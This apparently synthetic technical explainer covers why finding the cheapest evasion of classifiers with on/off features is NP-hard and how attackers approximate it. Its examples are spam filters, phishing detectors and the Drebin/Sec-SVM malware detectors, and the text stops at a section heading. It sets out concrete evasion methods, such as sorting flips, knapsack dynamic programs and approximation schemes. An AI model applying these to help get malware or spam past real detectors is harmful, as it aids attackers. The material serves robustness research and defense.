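# Finding the best evasion of a classifier with binary or discrete features: why it is hard and how it is approximated

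## What problem does the attacker solve, and what changes when features are discrete?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the classifier itself. Security researchers distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) follows that usage. The attacker usually looks for a small change, ideally the smallest, because a spammer gains nothing by getting a message past the filter if it no longer contains the advertisement.

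Much of the early work on evasion dealt with spam filters. A simple filter holds a fixed list of words and represents each message as a vector x with one entry (a feature) per word, set to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. The filter multiplies each entry by a weight learned from past mail and adds the results to get a score, f(x) = w·x. It flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold T. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained two linear filters of this kind on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 binary features. They called the distance between score and threshold the "gap", which is the amount by which the attacker has to lower the score.

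An invented filter scores messages on five words and has a threshold of 4. The message contains the first three words, so its score is 6.5 and its gap, the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, is 2.5. A flip is a change to one on/off feature in either direction.

| Word | Weight | In the message? | Flipping it lowers the score by | Cost of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | +3.0 | yes | 3.0 | 5 |
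| free | +2.0 | yes | 2.0 | 1 |
| click | +1.5 | yes | 1.5 | 1 |
| meeting | −1.2 | no | 1.2 | 1 |
| regards | −0.5 | no | 0.5 | 1 |

The word "prize" costs more to remove because the message is about a prize.

### Three ways to write the problem

Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed one and c(x, x′) for the cost of getting from one to the other. The minimum-cost form is

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ T.

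The optimal value of this problem is the minimal evasion cost at x. In the example it is 2, because no single flip of cost 1 evades the classifier, but deleting both "free" and "click" does. If every flip had the same cost, deleting only "prize" would be optimal.

The budget form fixes the cost and asks how far the score can fall:

minimise f(x′) subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B.

With B = 1, the attacker deletes "free" and the score is 4.5, which is still flagged. With B = 2, the score drops to 3. The smallest budget that works is again the minimal evasion cost. When costs are whole numbers, an attacker can find that budget by binary search, so a fast exact method for the budget form also gives one for the minimum-cost form. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as families of attack on a single problem with two objectives. The minimum-cost form measures how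 robust a classifier is at one input. The budget form suits a defender who has a particular attacker in mind, and it gives the most common statistic in the field, the share of inputs that an attack flips within a given budget. Cinà and colleagues point out that this share can change a great deal with the budget chosen.

The third version, the penalty form, drops the constraint and puts both aims into one sum:

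minimise f(x′) + λ·c(x, x′),

where λ sets how much score one unit of cost must buy. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, use it, with λ = 1, for an attacker who wants to look as harmless as possible and not merely to slip under the threshold. If the best x′ is still flagged, their attacker keeps the original message. The form is attractive because it can be easy. When the features are real numbers and the score is convex (its graph curves upward or is straight, so it has no false valleys), Li and Vorobeychik's version has a single solution that a standard method finds quickly.

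With discrete features, the penalty form can miss the lowest-cost evasion. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by 3 and has only two flips available. Flip A lowers the score by 10 at cost 4, and flip B lowers it by 3 at cost 2, so the lowest-cost evasion is B alone. For a linear score, the penalty form selects each flip separately, when its score reduction exceeds λ times its cost. It selects A when λ is below 2.5 and B only when λ is below 1.5, so no λ selects B without A. The lowest-cost evasion it can find is A alone, at cost 4 instead of 2.

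### Kinds of features, and the distance between two inputs

Binary features, like the words above, take two values. Categorical features take one of several unordered values, such as an occupation. Neural networks usually receive these in one-hot form, which *CaFA* (2025) defines as a vector with one binary entry per category, holding a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. Changing the category then requires flipping two entries at once, and most patterns of flips produce a vector that matches no category. This matters for tabular data, which can be mostly categorical. In the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark built from census records, 99 of the 105 features after encoding are categorical, according to *TabAttackBench* (2025).

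Ordinal features have an order and, as *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) notes, may be discrete or real-valued. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) studied a discrete case with 30 website features, each rated −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of a legitimate site). They let the attacker move features only upward and assigned each step an effort, from 1 unit for something superficial like the links on the page to 4 for something slow to build like the age of the domain. One unit stands for a change that takes at most a day.

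Such costs are one way to measure a change. The generic alternative is a distance. Four are common:

- L0, the Hamming distance, counts the features that differ.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the differences.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest single difference.

For images, the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances behave quite differently, so the choice among them matters. On binary features, L0, L1 and L2 all have the same minimiser. If two inputs differ in h features, their L0 and L1 distances are both h and their L2 distance is √h. The L∞ distance between any two different inputs is 1, however many features differ. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) makes both points. A limit on L∞, the usual way to define an imperceptible change to an image, therefore forbids every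 flip if it is below 1 and permits all of them otherwise.

With binary features, the distance reduces to the Hamming distance, which counts the features that change, possibly with a weight per feature (Σ αᵢ over the changed features). For spam filtering, *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) interprets this distance as the number of words the spammer has to modify, though that only approximates the spammer's effort. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) criticizes most research for letting attackers edit features directly, treating features as continuous and bounding the change by a norm, even though two texts with the same meaning may be far apart in feature space. Discrete formulations avoid the assumption of continuity, but they don't guarantee that any readable email corresponds to the edited vector.

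### What continuous features give the attacker

When features are real numbers and the score is smooth, the attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. Unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step against it lowers the score. The attacker takes that step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. For a complicated model, this isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that evades the classifier, but the attacker can nearly always find a step that lowers the score.

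Against a linear classifier this gives the exact answer. Moving feature i by an amount t lowers the score by |wᵢ|t and costs aᵢt, where aᵢ is the price of moving that feature by one unit. Each feature therefore closes the gap at a fixed rate, |wᵢ|/aᵢ points of score per unit of cost. A mixture of features closes it at some average of their rates, and an average cannot beat the best. So, as Lowd and Meek observed, the attacker changes only one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and pays

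gap ÷ maxᵢ(|wᵢ|/aᵢ).

In the example that feature is "free", with a ratio of 2, so the required change is 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25. This lowers the value of "free" from 1 to −0.25, which no real message can have. Restricting features to the range from 0 to 1 helps only in part. The attacker would then remove "free" entirely and a third of "click", for a total change of 1.33, which is still impossible because an email can't contain part of a word.

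Flips are also too large for the gradient to predict their effect reliably. Suppose a filter adds 3 points if a message contains either of two words, written as 3(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂). For a message with both words, the gradient is zero for each word. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, but deleting both removes all 3 points, so an attacker who considers one deletion at a time finds no useful first move. *TabAttackBench* found a related failure in practice. Against neural networks, DeepFool, a gradient attack built to find small L2 changes, altered at most 0.4% of the categorical features but 40–74% of the numerical ones. Another gradient attack, PGD, did change the one-hot encoded categorical features.

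### How large the search is, and what "hard" means

Binary features can't change in small steps, so the attacker has to choose which ones to flip. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 features out of 1,000. A computer testing a billion of these combinations per second would take about eight million years to try them all, and real filters have far more than 1,000 features.

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. A thousand numbers have too many possible orders to list, yet a computer can sort them in a few milliseconds because the structure of sorting lets it rule out almost every order without checking it. How hard evasion is depends on whether it has a similar structure.

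Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Is there an evasion of cost at most B?" is in NP for any classifier whose score can be computed in polynomial time, because a computer can check a candidate x′ by adding up its cost and running the classifier once. In general, no such quick check is known for a no answer.

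A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To show that evasion is NP-hard for some kind of classifier, a researcher takes a problem already known to be NP-hard and translates each instance of it into a classifier and an input, such that finding the best evasion would solve the original instance. No polynomial-time algorithm can then find the best evasion for every such classifier and input unless P = NP, which almost no specialist believes. In December 2026, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still listed the question as open. After a run of AI proofs in neighbouring areas, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would make every NP-hardness result about evasion unconditional.

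An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time, though older texts often treat the two as the same. Many of them relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve 3-SAT, the problem of setting on/off switches to satisfy a list of conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published 3-SAT algorithms fast enough to refute it. Those algorithms are not polynomial, and Eurasia Review cautions that they promise no practical speed-up.

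NP-hardness concerns the worst instances and doesn't describe the typical case. Right after proving an NP-hardness result for ensembles of decision trees, Kantchelian and colleagues remark that the models people actually train may be easy to evade.

One way around a hardness result is to accept an answer with a guaranteed approximation ratio, which limits how far the answer can be from the best. Lowd and Meek define the ratio for evasion: an algorithm has ratio k if the evasion it finds always has at most k times the minimum cost. With a ratio of 2 and a true minimum of 10 flips, the attacker may make up to 20. Some NP-hard problems allow ratios as close to 1 as one likes, and others allow no useful ratio.

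The running time of a pseudo-polynomial algorithm grows with the size of the numbers in the problem, not just with the number of digits needed to write them. The standard knapsack algorithm, applied here, keeps a table with one entry for every amount by which the score might fall. With weights rounded to three decimals, a gap of 2.5 needs 2,500 entries, and 1,000 features need about 2.5 million steps. Ten more decimals add only ten digits to each weight but multiply the work by ten billion, so the method's speed depends on how much precision the weights need.

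### Bounds from above and below, and who needs them

The cost of any successful attack is an upper bound on the minimal evasion cost. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because a better attack may exist. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget flips the label.

If the attacker in the example above could use fractions of words, the minimum cost would be 1.33. Every whole-word attack is also allowed in the fractional problem, so none can cost less than 1.33, and because all the costs are whole numbers, the true minimum is at least 2. Deleting "free" and "click" costs 2, so that attack is optimal, and there is no need to check the others.

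On large problems the two bounds can take very different amounts of work. Eurasia Review describes the search for the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units in March 2003, and by June researchers had proved that no tour was shorter than 855,528. Closing the remaining gap of 69 units took until May 2004, when Helsgaun's tour was proved to be the shortest. The whole computation used about 85 years of processor time.

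The upper bound is usually enough for an attacker. A modified input at distance 12 from the original still evades the classifier even if the minimum is 10, as long as the attacker's budget allows 12.

Weak attacks are a bigger problem for defenders who measure robustness, because they make a model look more robust than it is. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. The same attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Even the best result is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would evade the classifier.

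Allagan and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the minimum exactly. Their search tries changes in order of increasing cost and stops at the first that works, which takes a median of 0.3 seconds because low-cost evasions are so common. All four model types they tested separated phishing from legitimate sites almost perfectly on unaltered data, yet each had a median minimal evasion cost of 2 units, and between 82% and 96% of the edits fell on three features. This pattern would be much harder to trust if the attack could have missed lower-cost evasions.

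A defender who trains against evasion has to solve the attacker's problem many times. Li and Vorobeychik's method trains a classifier, computes the attacker's best response for every malicious example, adds the resulting evasions to the training data and repeats, usually for 5 to 20 rounds. Solving the problem exactly at every step usually takes too much computation, so the defender uses a heuristic. Li and Vorobeychik warn that a heuristic underestimates the true attack, which leaves the classifier hardened against an opponent weaker than the real one.

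## How hard is the simplest case, a linear classifier with on/off features?

A linear classifier adds up one contribution per feature, so the effect of a flip does not depend on the attacker's other flips, unlike in the two-word filter of the previous section. Each flip has a fixed score reduction and a fixed cost, and the attacker needs the lowest-cost set of flips whose reductions add up to at least the gap. How hard it is to find that set depends mostly on the costs.

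### Equal costs: sort the flips

Let rᵢ be the amount by which flipping feature i lowers the score. It equals wᵢ if the feature is present, because the flip removes it, and −wᵢ if the feature is absent. Only flips with positive rᵢ help the attacker. If all flips cost the same, the attacker makes the helpful ones in decreasing order of rᵢ until the sum of their rᵢ reaches the gap.

This procedure finds the smallest number of flips that evades the classifier. Suppose it stops after k flips. The k − 1 largest reductions must add up to less than the gap, or it would have stopped earlier. No other set of k − 1 or fewer flips lowers the score by more, so evasion takes at least k flips.

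The same list solves the budget form for every budget, because the best B flips are the first B on the list. If some flips are off limits, the attacker removes them before sorting, and the proof still holds. All of this assumes that the attacker knows the weights. Lowd and Meek's label-only attack, covered in a later section, comes within a factor of two of the minimum without knowing them.

### Unequal costs: where sorting fails

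Once flips differ in cost, a flip that lowers the score a lot may also cost a lot. Suppose the score must fall by 10 and the attacker has three flips to choose from.

| Flip | Lowers the score by | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

A natural fix is to sort by the last column, which is the greedy method for this problem. The attacker flips A first and still needs to lower the score by 1 point. The smallest remaining flip lowers it by 5, so the attacker flips B at a cost of 4, which brings the total cost to 10. Flipping B and C instead lowers the score by exactly 10 points and costs 8.

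If the attacker could make fractional flips, up to one whole flip per feature, the greedy method would be optimal. It would take all of A and a fifth of B, for a total cost of 6 + 0.8 = 6.8. The true minimum is therefore at least 6.8, and no combination of the three costs adds up to 7, so 8 is optimal.

The fractional solution also bounds the excess cost of the greedy attack. The greedy attacker makes the same flips as the fractional one, except that the last flip must be whole, so the greedy cost exceeds the minimum by less than the cost of that flip. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018) gives a corresponding condition, that the greedy method is a good approximation when each item's cost is small relative to the optimum. For a spammer who needs fifty low-cost words, the excess is a small fraction of the total.

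When one flip has a high cost, the greedy attack can cost far more than the optimum. Suppose there is also a flip D that lowers the score by 100 at a cost of 70. Its ratio is 1.43, between those of A and B, so the greedy attacker chooses A and then D, for a total cost of 76, while the optimum is still 8. Scaling up D's score reduction and cost together makes this gap arbitrarily large.

### The integer program, and why it is NP-hard

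Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, wrote the problem with unequal costs as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Their target was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filtering. From past mail, naive Bayes estimates how often each feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, and it treats the features as independent within each class. The probabilities then multiply, so their logarithms add:

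log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)].

The term for each feature is its log-odds. With on/off features this is a linear classifier.

The threshold depends on how the filter's owner values each outcome. In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, a correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. With −10, the filter flags a message only if the odds of spam exceed 5.5, a threshold of about 1.7 in log-odds. With −1,000, the threshold is about 6.2. A larger penalty for blocking legitimate mail therefore leaves the attacker a smaller gap to close.

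Let Δᵢᵥ be the amount by which the score falls when feature i changes from its present value to v, and let Wᵢᵥ be the cost of that change. The variable δᵢᵥ is 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 otherwise. The attacker solves:

minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ Δᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ gap,

Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for every feature i, and every δᵢᵥ is 0 or 1.

The per-feature constraint stops the attacker from giving one feature two new values at once. It changes nothing for an on/off feature, which has only one other value, but it can matter a great deal for a feature with several. If B and C were alternative values of one feature instead of two separate features, the attacker could not combine them, and the minimum in the example would rise from 8 to 10. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer also sends the original message if the cheapest evasion costs more than a delivered message is worth.

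They show that the program is NP-hard by reducing the 0-1 knapsack problem to it. In that problem, a packer has items with sizes and values and wants the most valuable selection that fits into a bag. If the items have a total size of S and the bag holds K, this is the same as leaving out items with a total size of at least S − K while losing as little value as possible. The reduction creates one feature per item, with the item's size as the score reduction and its value as the cost, and sets the gap to S − K. The minimum-cost evasion is then the best set of items to leave out.

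The A, B, C example is such an instance. The sizes 9, 5 and 5 add up to 19, so a gap of 10 corresponds to a bag of size 9. The most valuable packing is A alone, so the attacker should flip the two features left out, B and C.

### Why this hardness is mild

Bentz and Le Bodic (2016) point out in *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"* that knapsack problems are only weakly NP-hard. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm solves them quickly unless their numbers need many digits, whereas strongly NP-hard problems stay hard even when all the numbers are small.

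The algorithm that Dalvi and colleagues use is a dynamic program, which solves a large problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones. They first round the log-odds to whole multiples of some small unit. Let M(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w units using only the first i features. Reducing it by nothing costs nothing, and reducing it with no features is impossible. Every other entry follows from the row before it:

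M(i, w) = minimum over v of [ M(i − 1, w − Δᵢᵥ) + Wᵢᵥ ].

The options for v include leaving the feature unchanged, which has zero cost and zero effect. The table for the example is small enough to print.

| Flips available | Cost of a fall of 1 to 5 | Cost of a fall of 6 to 9 | Cost of a fall of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | impossible |
| A and B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 6 | 8 |

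The bottom right entry is the lower of two costs. Without C, a fall of 10 costs 10, as the row above shows. With C, which costs 4, the attacker still needs a fall of 5, which costs another 4, for a total of 8. The greedy attacker never compares these options because it chooses A first and keeps it for the rest of the search.

If the gap is W units, the running time is at most proportional to W times the total number of feature values, since the program considers each value once for each target. Finer rounding increases W and slows the program in proportion. To guarantee that the program's answer evades the real classifier, an attacker can round every reduction down and the gap up. The answer may then be somewhat worse than the best evasion.

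Dalvi and colleagues add two pruning rules. One identifies messages that are not worth changing. Dividing the gap by the best ratio of reduction to cost among the flips gives a lower bound on the cost of closing it. If that bound is at least the value of getting through, the attacker gives up without running the program. In the example the best ratio is 1.5, so closing a gap of 10 must cost at least 6.67. If a delivered message is worth 6, the search ends there. If it is worth 7, the attacker has to run the program, which gives a minimum cost of 8, so changing the message is still not worthwhile.

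The other rule helps when there are many possible changes but few distinct costs. If several new values of a feature cost the same, the attacker needs only the one with the largest reduction. Dalvi and colleagues also shorten the list of changes at each cost level, keeping only the largest reductions that together close the gap. The sorting argument above shows that this is safe for on/off features. When a feature has several values at different costs, the shortened list can miss the optimum, which may combine a lower-cost value of that feature with a change that was cut from the list.

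### Approximation with a guarantee

Rounding the score reductions gives no fixed guarantee on the cost. A set of flips that exactly closes the gap may appear to fall slightly short after rounding, and the next-best set may have a much higher cost. A fully polynomial approximation scheme avoids this by rounding the costs instead, so every solution it considers still evades the classifier. *FPTAS for Knapsack via Scaling* (Spoerhase, 2019) gives the standard definition. For any ε > 0, the scheme finds a solution whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε.

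Bentz and Le Bodic work out such a scheme for the minimum knapsack problem, which is the attacker's problem with on/off features. For n flips it goes as follows:

1. Find a solution whose cost U is at most twice the minimum. A known algorithm does this in about n² steps.
2. Set a unit Z = εU / 2n, divide every cost by Z and round up to a whole number.
3. Solve the rounded problem exactly with a dynamic program over total cost. The rounded costs add up to an amount that grows only as n²/ε, so the work grows as n³/ε.

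Rounding up adds less than Z to the cost of each flip. A solution has at most n flips, so the total error is at most nZ = εU/2. This is at most ε times the minimum cost, because U is at most twice the minimum. In the example, the greedy solution gives U = 10. With ε = 0.5, Z is about 0.83, and the costs 6, 4 and 4 become 8, 5 and 5 in units of Z. B and C together cost 10 units and A and B cost 13, so the scheme finds the optimum of 8, although it only guarantees a cost of at most 12.

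An n³ running time is still slow for a filter with many thousands of words. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* describes schemes whose running time is nearly linear in n, plus a polynomial in 1/ε. They combine a dynamic program with greedy selection, which is accurate only for flips whose cost is small relative to the optimum.

### The spam experiment of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on two email collections. One of them, Ling-Spam, holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A delivered spam message was worth 20 to the attacker, so the changes to it could cost at most 20 in total. In one scenario, each added word cost 1, so the attacker could add at most 20 words. In another, each added character cost 0.1, so the limit was 200 characters. In the third, the attacker could only replace words with synonyms from the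 WordNet dictionary, at a cost of 1 each.

The table gives the number of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages that the naive Bayes filter missed, for each penalty on blocking a legitimate message.

| Attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Adding words, equal costs | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Adding words, cost by length | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |

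When every added word carries the same penalty, the attacker only has to sort the words, which took under 5 milliseconds per message on a 2004 computer. Only one scenario gives different words different penalties, based on their length. This version is NP-hard and took around 500 milliseconds per message, with the longest runs on messages whose log-odds were above 50.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to account for the attack. For each incoming message, it estimates how likely an optimally disguised spam message would be to look the same. With this filter, misses under both word-adding attacks returned to the level without any attack (93 or 94 at a penalty of 10), and misses under the synonym attack came to 164. The result depends on the attacker using exactly the strategy and costs built into the filter.

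When the attacker and the filter took turns adapting in the equal-cost word scenario, they never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that the attacker added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the attacker dropped them, and they then looked legitimate again.

### Spreading the weights

A defender can make evasion harder by spreading the classifier's weight over more features. By the sorting proof, the minimum number of flips under equal costs is the smallest k for which the k largest reductions add up to at least the gap, so a classifier that relies on a few large weights is easy to evade. Suppose a message contains every word on a filter's list and scores 12, and the attacker must lower the score by 6. If the list has four words with a weight of 3 each, the attacker has to delete two. If it has 24 words with a weight of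 0.5 each, the attacker has to delete 12.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, turned this into a training method. They showed that the average fall in a linear score over K flips is at most the average of the K largest absolute weights, which never exceeds the single largest absolute weight. If the absolute weights add up to 1 over d features, the largest possible fall from one flip lies between 1/d, when all weights are equal in size, and 1, when one feature has all the weight. Their method, Sec-SVM, therefore puts an upper and a lower limit on every weight of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible. The training problem stays convex, so it remains practical on large datasets.

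Their test case was Drebin, a detector that represents an Android app as a vector of on/off features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of benign apps. The simulated attacker modified the feature vectors with the sorting method, skipping any feature whose removal would break the app.

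When the attacker knew the weights, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen. Sec-SVM's largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the standard SVM and about 1 for an older approach that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard SVM.

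A detector with evenly spread weights is less simple, because it has to use many features, including redundant ones. No choice of weights can protect against an attacker who makes a malicious app's features match those of a benign app, because no classifier can separate identical inputs. Demontis and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the weights and made malicious apps resemble benign ones feature by feature. After many changes, the malicious and benign feature vectors were almost the same.

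Sec-SVM did much worse in later tests that allowed more feature changes. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports a competition in which detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 were tested on malware from 2020 to 2022. Sec-SVM detected 75.4% of the unaltered malware, but only 15.0% after up to 25 feature changes, 10.6% after up to 50 and 5.4% after up to 100. The plain Drebin detector fell from 77.3% to 0.5% after up to 25 changes. Sec-SVM's more even weights still helped, but 25 changes were enough to get most malware past it. The winning entry, a sequence of neural networks, still detected 43.3% after up to 25 changes and 19.9% after up to 100.

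In *More Is Never Less* (November 2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro tested Sec-SVM against an attacker who knew the model and could only add features, in groups that occur together in benign apps. By adding up to 100 groups per app, the attacker always evaded both Sec-SVM and plain Drebin. Monthly retraining on attacked apps lowered the attacker's success rate to between 86% and 90% against Sec-SVM but left it at 100% against Drebin. On unaltered apps, Sec-SVM's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was 26.9, compared with 30.5 for Drebin. Because adding a group counts as one change but can alter many features, an attacker can evade a classifier with evenly spread weights in far fewer changes than the number of single-feature flips would suggest.

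## Why is the problem intractable for non-linear classifiers?

An attacker can quickly check whether a linear classifier can be evaded by making every flip that lowers the score and seeing whether it falls past the decision threshold. Only finding the best evasion is hard, and only mildly so. With a non-linear classifier, finding any evasion at all can be NP-hard. Sometimes the difficulty comes from the score function itself, which would be just as hard to lower with real-valued features. In other cases it comes entirely from the requirement that each feature be either on or off.

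### A score that is easy with fractions and hard without

To isolate what discreteness adds, take a score that has no other source of difficulty. A classifier has a whole-number weight aᵢ for each on/off feature and a whole-number target t, and it flags x whenever

(a·x − t)² > 1/2.

It therefore passes only inputs whose weighted sum is almost exactly t. The score is convex.

Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 9 and 14, which add up to 31, and the target is 18. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, the attacker can set all four to 18/31, which gives a score of zero. Finding the nearest evasion is also routine, because the accepted inputs form a flat band between two parallel planes, and minimising a distance over such a band is a standard convex problem. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights either. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) gave an attack on classifiers that split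 the feature space into two sets, one of them convex. It finds undetected inputs at nearly the minimum distance from the attacker's original input, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the precision required.

With on/off features, the weighted sum is always a whole number, so the score is either 0 or at least 1. An input evades the classifier only if the weights of its on features add up to exactly t. If t is 17, an attacker who starts with all features off can turn on the features with weights 3 and 14 (or 3, 5 and 9, which takes one more flip). If t is 18, no subset of the weights works, so no evasion exists. Deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

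*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same problem to show that attacks on text classifiers are hard. The attacker may replace up to m words of a document, each with an alternative from a short list, to raise the classifier's output for a chosen label. The paper states that this is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers. In the proof, each word has a vector whose only non-zero entry is a number sᵢ, and every replacement has the zero vector. The attacker tries to bring the sum of the vectors as close as possible to a target W, and can match it exactly only if some of the numbers add up to W.

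The formula in Lei and colleagues' appendix mistakenly maximizes the squared distance from the target, when the argument requires minimizing it. Maximizing it would be trivial, since with positive numbers the farthest sum comes from keeping every word or replacing every word. Minimizing it would be easy if a word could be a blend of the original and its replacement, because the problem would then be least-squares fitting with limits on the variables. The hardness that Lei and colleagues prove for their convex case therefore comes entirely from having to either keep or replace each word.

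This NP-hardness is also only weak, like that of the knapsack problem. With 1,000 weights of at most 1,000 each, a program that lists every reachable total needs about a billion steps, but this method would be infeasible with thirty-digit weights. The hardness also depends on the accepted band being narrow. If the band is at least as wide as the largest weight, an attacker who starts below it and turns on features one by one cannot jump over it.

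### Several linear filters at once

The squared score is equivalent to two linear filters, one that flags sums that are too high and one that flags sums that are too low. An input has to get past both. With more filters, the problem is hard even when the numbers involved have few digits.

The 3-SAT problem shows why. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, each of which joins three on/off variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. A small example has three variables and four clauses:

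1. p or q or r
2. (not p) or q or r
3. p or (not q) or r
4. p or q or (not r)

Each clause of the 3-SAT formula becomes a linear filter that counts how many of its three parts are true and flags the input if the count is below 1. For the clause (¬p ∨ q ∨ r), the count is (1 − p) + q + r. An input that passes every filter satisfies the formula, so finding one is as hard as 3-SAT. Because every weight is +1 or −1, the problem is strongly NP-hard, so no pseudo-polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP.

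The problem is easy if features can take fractional values. Setting every feature to 1/2 gives every filter a count of 1.5, which evades the classifier for any 3-SAT formula. Finding the nearest fractional evasion in L1 distance is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

The difficulty depends on how the filters are combined as well as on the filters themselves. If the system raises an alarm only when all the filters agree, the attacker has to evade just one of them. If all flips count equally, the attacker can sort the flips for each filter by their effect on its score, then choose the solution with the fewest flips. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies such combinations.

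A defender can also choose one of several classifiers at random for each input. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) analyses this defence for real-valued features. The attacker adds noise of limited length to maximise the loss, which is the total probability of the classifiers that the noise fools. With n linear classifiers and two classes, the space splits into at most 2ⁿ convex regions, and all points in a region fool the same classifiers. The attacker can compute the shortest noise that reaches each region, then choose the region with the highest loss among those within the length limit. For a fixed number of classifiers, this takes time polynomial in the number of features.

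When the number of classifiers also grows, Perdomo and Singer prove that finding noise with a loss of exactly B is NP-complete, again by reduction from subset sum. Classifier i looks only at feature i, and the defender chooses it with probability pᵢ. The input is at the origin, where a tiny increase in feature i fools classifier i. The attacker can therefore fool any subset of the classifiers, and the loss is the sum of their probabilities, so it can equal B only if some of the probabilities add up to B.

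An attacker has no reason to want a loss of exactly B, though, and the largest loss is easy to get in this construction because nudging every feature upward fools all the classifiers. Finding the largest loss is still hard in general, for a different reason. David Johnson and Franco Preparata showed in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the hemisphere that contains the most points from a given set on a sphere in many dimensions. If the points are the weight vectors of equally likely classifiers and the input is at the origin, the centre of that hemisphere is the direction of noise that fools the most classifiers.

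Perdomo and Singer also identify an easy case, when some noise within the budget fools every classifier. They add up the amounts by which the classifiers are still right, counting zero for any that are already wrong. This sum is convex, so gradient descent can get as close to the optimum as desired. But with binary features, finding noise that fools every classifier is the 3-SAT problem above.

In one experiment, five linear classifiers were trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, each with a random 75% of the pixels blanked out. The strongest attack on any single classifier left at least one other classifier correct on all 100 test images. Attacking the average of the five, which is itself a linear classifier, left the most resistant classifier right 65% of the time. A search over all the regions reduced this to 34%, and choosing at random among several noise vectors reduced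 it to 15%. An attack that is optimal against the average can therefore be far from optimal against the set. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) likewise found that existing attacks do not suit randomised mixtures, and proposed a new one with guarantees for linear classifiers and two classes.

### Ensembles of decision trees

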